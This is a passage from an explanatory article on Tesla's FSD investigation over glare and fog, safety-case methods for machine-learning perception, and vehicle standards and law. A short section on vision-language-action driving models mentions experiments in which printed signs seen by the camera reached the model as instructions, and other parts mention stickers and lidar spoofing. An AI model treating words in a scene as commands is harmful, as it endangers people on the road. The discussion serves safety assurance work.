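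The name suggests that the network receives nearly raw sensor readings, before they are processed into a picture for people. That could preserve detail in very bright and very dark areas. It could not recover a pixel that had already reached the sensor's maximum, and it would not remove the effects of fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. Even if the claim is correct for glare, it does not address the whole investigation.

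Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have also made broad public claims about FSD, and NHTSA asks the company to check 15 of them against the system's actual capabilities. In one post, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user said that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. A driver who believed the posts would have less reason to take over when fog appears.

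Tesla cites collision statistics to argue that FSD is safer than human driving. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for 12 months in North America: one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged, one per 2,031,221 miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, and one per 660,164 miles for the average US driver. Teslas using FSD therefore travelled about three times as far per major collision as manually driven Teslas, and about nine times as far as the average US driver. Nobody has independently audited the figures, and they reflect the combined performance of FSD and the drivers who correct it.

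These totals do not separate glare and fog from clear weather, so they don't show whether the monitor works. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 15 seconds in its request. If FSD hands over six seconds before a crash, Tesla does not count it, even though a car travelling at 25 m/s would be only 150 metres from the impact at handover.

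In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which it claims handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that Tesla has not defined the measure or the baseline, and that the driver must still watch the road at all times. The new version replaces the graphics on the centre screen with a realistic generated video of the surroundings. Unless the video shows gaps in the camera data, it could give the driver a clearer view of the road than the cameras captured.

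### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. The answers on detection distances and warning intervals were still due in August. Digital Trends' timeline of Tesla investigations, which covers events up to mid-October 2026, lists the March upgrade but no later recall or closure.

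The public may never see those distances. Nearly all of the 55 documents that Land Line counted on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. One earlier response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

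## The safety case, the standards and the law

NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cars can see in fog only after crashes, because US law does not require carmakers to demonstrate this before selling a car. In a safety case, the developer states what the car can safely do and in which conditions, and gives the grounds for believing this, so that someone else can check them before the car is on the road.

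### From one claim to its evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

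"The car detects pedestrians in time in light fog" is too vague to be a claim because "in time" and "light" can't be checked. Using the braking figures given earlier, a checkable version would be that the car detects a pedestrian standing in its lane from at least 65 metres away when visibility is at least 150 metres and the car is travelling at no more than 20 m/s. The car needs 43.3 metres to stop, which leaves 21.7 metres, enough to miss ten images at ten images a second. By the Koschmieder model, a pedestrian 65 metres away keeps 27 per cent of her contrast when visibility is 150 metres.

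| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians from 65 m at 150 m visibility | Recordings in real fog of measured density, with synthetic fog to fill gaps | The recordings come from one region or one camera |
| Slightly different fog does not change its decisions | A bound on fog density, computed for a sample of scenes | Real fog departs from the formula |
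| The car stops even if the detector misses ten images | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | A dark coat against a dark hedge causes a longer run of misses |
| The car slows down when visibility falls below 150 m | Missed degradations and delays, counted on recorded drives | A fog bank begins beyond the stretch of road that the monitor measures |
| Faults and attacks do not hide her | Fault injection and a threat analysis | Someone invents a new attack |

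The developer has to show that the five supporting claims are sufficient together, and writing the argument down can expose gaps between them. Suppose the monitor takes two seconds to react. The car then travels 40 metres into thicker fog before it begins to slow, and nothing in the table covers those two seconds. The developer could close this gap by testing the detector down to 100 metres' visibility or by setting the monitor to trigger at 200 metres.

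A robustness radius or a bound on fog density supports only the second row. Even if the radius or bound is mathematically correct, the main claim can still be false because the brakes respond late.

### AMLAS, the York method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained network. It consists of reusable argument patterns and a process for producing the evidence, which runs alongside development. The process has six stages, illustrated here with the fog claim:

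1. *Scoping.* Engineers decide what the network contributes to the vehicle's safety, for example finding the pedestrian but not choosing the speed.
2. *Safety requirements.* They turn this into requirements on the network, such as detection from 65 metres at 150 metres' visibility.
3. *Data.* They specify and collect data that match the requirements, including enough pedestrians in fog, and divide them into development, internal test and verification sets.
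4. *Learning.* They train the network and check it on the internal test set.
5. *Verification.* They test it on data that had no influence on training, or use formal proof.
6. *Deployment.* They install the network in the vehicle and test the whole system in its operational design domain.

Each AMLAS stage from the second onwards ends with its own argument, and the full process produces 34 documents, datasets and other items of evidence. As *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the network's performance and robustness. The developer has to work out and defend how robust the network must be.

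### SMIRK, a published example

Carmakers rarely publish complete safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) wrote one for public use, which they believe was the first comprehensive application of AMLAS by people other than its creators. SMIRK is a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency on country roads, and it exists only in a simulator.

Its radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image at that spot for a pedestrian. A second program, the "safety cage", rejects images that are too unlike the training data. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

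The team identified two hazards. Failing to detect a pedestrian is likely to be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian can also be fatal, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. The main safety requirement is therefore that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The requirements for the network include a number for each hazard.

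| Property | Target | Applies within |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying pedestrians | 93% | 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% | 50 m |
| False pedestrians per image | At most 0.1% | 80 m |
| Runs of five images with no more than one miss | 99% | 80 m |
| Error in position | At most 50 cm | 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | – |

The fourth target is stricter than it looks. If the network missed 7 per cent of images independently, 4.2 per cent of five-image runs would contain two or more misses, over four times the permitted share. Meeting the target would require a miss rate of at most about 3.3 per cent. If misses cluster, as they do when a pedestrian is hard to see in every image, the rate might have to be even lower.

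Borg and colleagues adapted these targets from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings, and the 93 per cent comes from a worked example in AMLAS. They tied the four-second limit to the hazard by checking it against braking distances. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 80 metres in four seconds and needs 43.3 metres to stop. The 93 per cent target is not linked to an acceptable number of deaths.

Under the robustness requirements, the network must work throughout its operational design domain, for pedestrians of any size or appearance in any upright pose. A tester can reproduce this variation in a simulator, but the requirements set no robustness radius and no disturbance size at which the network may begin to fail.

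Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the network is sufficient, and that even this very restricted system needed a large safety case. They also found that simulated data are a particularly weak source of negative examples, the objects that SMIRK must not brake for. This matters for the second hazard because a real road contains far more things that resemble a pedestrian than a simulator's catalogue does.

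The team acknowledges several limits of its safety case. The case excludes attacks because the safety standard it follows does. The evidence comes from testing, with no formal verification of the network, because the team considered testing much more mature. The system tests follow a fixed grid of situations, but a search might have found worse ones. Only people from the co-authors' organisations took part in the two formal inspections of the requirements and data. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

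### Which standard covers which error

Faults, the limits of working sensors and attacks each have their own standard, and two newer documents deal with AI.

| Standard | Source of error | What it asks about robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | That the vehicle stays safe when a component malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of a system that works as built | That developers find and reduce the conditions that make it hazardous |
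| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Attack | That developers assess threats and treat the risks throughout the vehicle's life |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles, from faults or limits | That developers derive requirements for the AI and argue that it meets them |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | None in particular | How to state robustness properties and check them with formal methods |

None of the five sets a minimum robustness radius or a maximum error rate for a perception network. ISO 26262 does contain numerical targets, but they apply to random hardware failures. In its strictest class, such failures should cause a dangerous malfunction less than once in 100 million hours. This target does not apply when a network overlooks a pedestrian while the hardware is working correctly.

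ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers that case. As Borg and colleagues describe its process, developers first test known hazardous situations, then explore for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. In October 2025 ISO registered its entry for the next edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which keeps the aim of avoiding unreasonable risk from such limits.

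SOTIF covers foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes attacks. Those fall under ISO/SAE 21434, which requires developers to assess how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do. The standard describes an engineering process and prescribes no particular defence, so a developer has to supply separate evidence of how easily a sticker or a laser fools the network.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 offers one way to produce evidence for the safety case. One of the properties it describes is stability, meaning that the output stays the same throughout a defined set of inputs. A certified radius establishes this property. However, the developer still chooses the set, and the proofs available in 2026 cover much smaller networks than a car needs.

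ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It gives no general threshold, on the grounds that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project has to make its own assurance argument and re-evaluate it periodically while the vehicles are in use.

ISO marked the specification "to be revised" in February 2026, and in March abandoned an earlier proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*. On 7 October, it registered two projects for a full International Standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Later parts are meant to add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Registration is an early step, so the 2024 text is still the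 one to use.

A technical report that ISO began in June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, may bring more agreement on what to measure. It is unlikely to set a binding threshold, because technical reports do not impose requirements. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, the software part of the next ISO 26262, is at the stage where ISO's national members examine a draft.

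### Three divided by the failure rate

Without a threshold from a standard, a developer has to choose a failure rate and show that the car stays below it. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

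(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

To show with 95% confidence that a detector's failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) independent encounters without a failure. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* for small *p*, this is about 3 ÷ *p*. Showing that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand in light fog therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Three thousand images of the same pedestrian are not enough, because they are not independent.

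For deaths the numbers become enormous. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in a 2016 study:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles without a death

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Driving these distances would show only that the car is no worse than average, and proving that it is somewhat better would take far more driving.

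A fleet of 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in five months at the same pace. A large operator could therefore realistically use mileage as evidence, but only after putting thousands of cars on the road, so mileage cannot justify the initial deployment. The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant. If fog makes up 1 per cent of driving, proving the same rate in fog alone takes 27.5 billion miles of total driving.

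The car must also stay the same for its earlier miles to count fully as evidence. Engineers told Saeeda and Abraham that software changes faster than they can reverify it, and that risk scores shift as the methods of analysis change. After a network is retrained, the miles driven with the earlier version count only to the extent that the developer can show the two versions behave alike.

### Keeping the uncertainty visible

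The CUBICS method, which Herd and colleagues developed to estimate a detector's performance separately for each situation, makes it harder to hide a lack of evidence behind an average. It uses subjective logic, a calculus that divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes and *s* failures:

- Belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- Disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
- Uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)
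- Estimated chance of success = belief + starting assumption × uncertainty

The detector found five of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk in the BDD100K images, which gives a belief of 0.208, an uncertainty of 0.083 and an estimate of 0.25. Under the corresponding statistical model, the true chance of detection has a 95 per cent probability of lying between about 0.10 and 0.44. For all 24,650 people together, the uncertainty is only 0.00008, but this figure does not measure the uncertainty in fog.

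Herd and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial problem with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates had settled close to the true values, though the uncertainty ranges for rare situations were still wider. On the driving images, weighting each situation by how often it occurs gave the same overall detection rate as pooling the data, 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty. The method's benefit is therefore that it shows when the evidence is thin.

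The method depends on knowing which situation each image belongs to. When this is uncertain, CUBICS can split an observation between situations, for example counting 0.8 of a failure towards rain and 0.2 towards clear weather. Herd and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by moving clear-weather results into other situations, and concluded that this mislabelling does not lead to overconfidence.

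Their own formulas suggest, however, that a small labelling error can make the most dangerous situation look both safer and better understood. If 1 per cent of the clear-daylight results were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, that would add about 42 people to the original 22. The estimated chance of detection would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The method counts a missed pedestrian in front of the car the same as one far away, gives old data the same weight as new, and does not cover attacks or conditions that nobody listed. The number of situations multiplies with every factor added, so most would have few observations or none.

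### Arguing against the safety case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that an analyst should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work.

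One response is to write the doubts into the safety case. Safety engineers call these doubts defeaters, and the last column of the fog table lists five. In eliminative argumentation, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, confidence in a claim grows as evidence removes the reasons to doubt it. If the fog recordings all come from one region, the developer can make recordings in other regions, narrow the claim to that region, or leave the doubt stated in the case for the assessor to see.

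This improves on a list of favourable results, but a team can still overlook the doubt that matters or write weak ones that are easy to dismiss. Eliminating nine doubts out of ten does not make a claim 90 per cent certain, because the tenth may concern a fatal failure. The method works best when the people raising the doubts have no stake in the product's release. SMIRK's inspections did not meet this condition.

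### Cars that take instructions

Vision-language-action models, which turn images and words into driving commands, need claims that older safety cases lack. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote one argument pattern for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions from its user and another for the claim that it accepts safe ones. They applied both to SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera.

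The team began with a conventional hazard analysis and combined the system's functions with nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking, turning at a junction and reversing. Hazard analysis normally considers only what can go wrong, so they added "safe events" that describe what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction. Each manoeuvre then becomes a branch of the argument and needs its own evidence.

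Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the scene. Obeying "reverse" is harmless on an empty drive but could kill a child behind the car, and a model that fails to detect the child has no basis for refusing. The claim that the model refuses dangerous instructions therefore depends on the claim that it perceives the scene correctly, which is harder to support in fog or when the sensors are dirty.

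Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions and inconsistent perception to future work. Their patterns concern what the user tells the car. In the *CHAI* experiments, however, printed signs reached the model through the camera, so a safety case would need a further claim that the model does not treat words in the scene as instructions.

Leveson's criticism also applies here. The procedure includes a search of the system's documentation for evidence supporting each lowest-level claim, but no search for evidence against it. The work provides a structure for an argument but does not establish that SimLingo is safe.

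### International and European rules

Most countries outside North America approve a vehicle type before sale, often under United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its detection range and compensate for them, for example by staying off, slowing down or handing control back to the driver.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026, and UN vehicle regulations adopted in June normally enter into force the following January. The draft legally requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. The driving system must detect when it is leaving its operational design domain and bring the car to a safe condition. The draft sets no required robustness radius for perception, so the assessor has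 to judge whether the manufacturer's evidence is sufficient.

UN Regulation 155 covers attacks on vehicles. It requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system, assess and reduce the risks to each vehicle type, and monitor for new attacks. Its list of threats deals mainly with communications, software and data, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. This can reasonably include a sticker that hides a stop sign from a vehicle's perception system, although the regulation contains no test for it.

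The European Union applies these cybersecurity rules through its own type approval. Its Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles also requires the system to respond to failures and to the limits of its operational design domain. Unusually, the regulation suggests a numerical safety criterion, an indicative one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure.

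By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets the European figure takes 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. The American average used above would be about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours at that speed, so the European figure is stricter. It applies to the whole vehicle and does not set a required radius for a network.

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal wording on adversarial disturbance. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and to have measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

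### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets no separate limits for fog or attack, so a car that cannot cope with fog has to meet this general standard by recognising the fog and responding safely, as a careful driver would. The government planned to have the full system of authorisation and in-use regulation running in the second half of 2027.

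In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard requires them to show in advance that an automated driving system perceives the road well enough. NHTSA collects crash reports and can seek a recall when it finds a defect. Its Tesla investigation relies on that recall power. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless testing or services.

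One federal rule does address degraded sensing, but it covers automatic emergency braking, a simpler function than automated driving. NHTSA issued the standard in 2024, with a deadline of September 2029 for most new cars. It includes tests with pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also requires the braking system to detect malfunctions, including a loss of performance from an obstructed sensor, and show the driver a warning. Federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary. An American manufacturer can therefore sell a car without testing its perception against altered signs or lidar spoofing, unless it also sells that model in a country that applies the UN rules and the assessor there asks for such tests.
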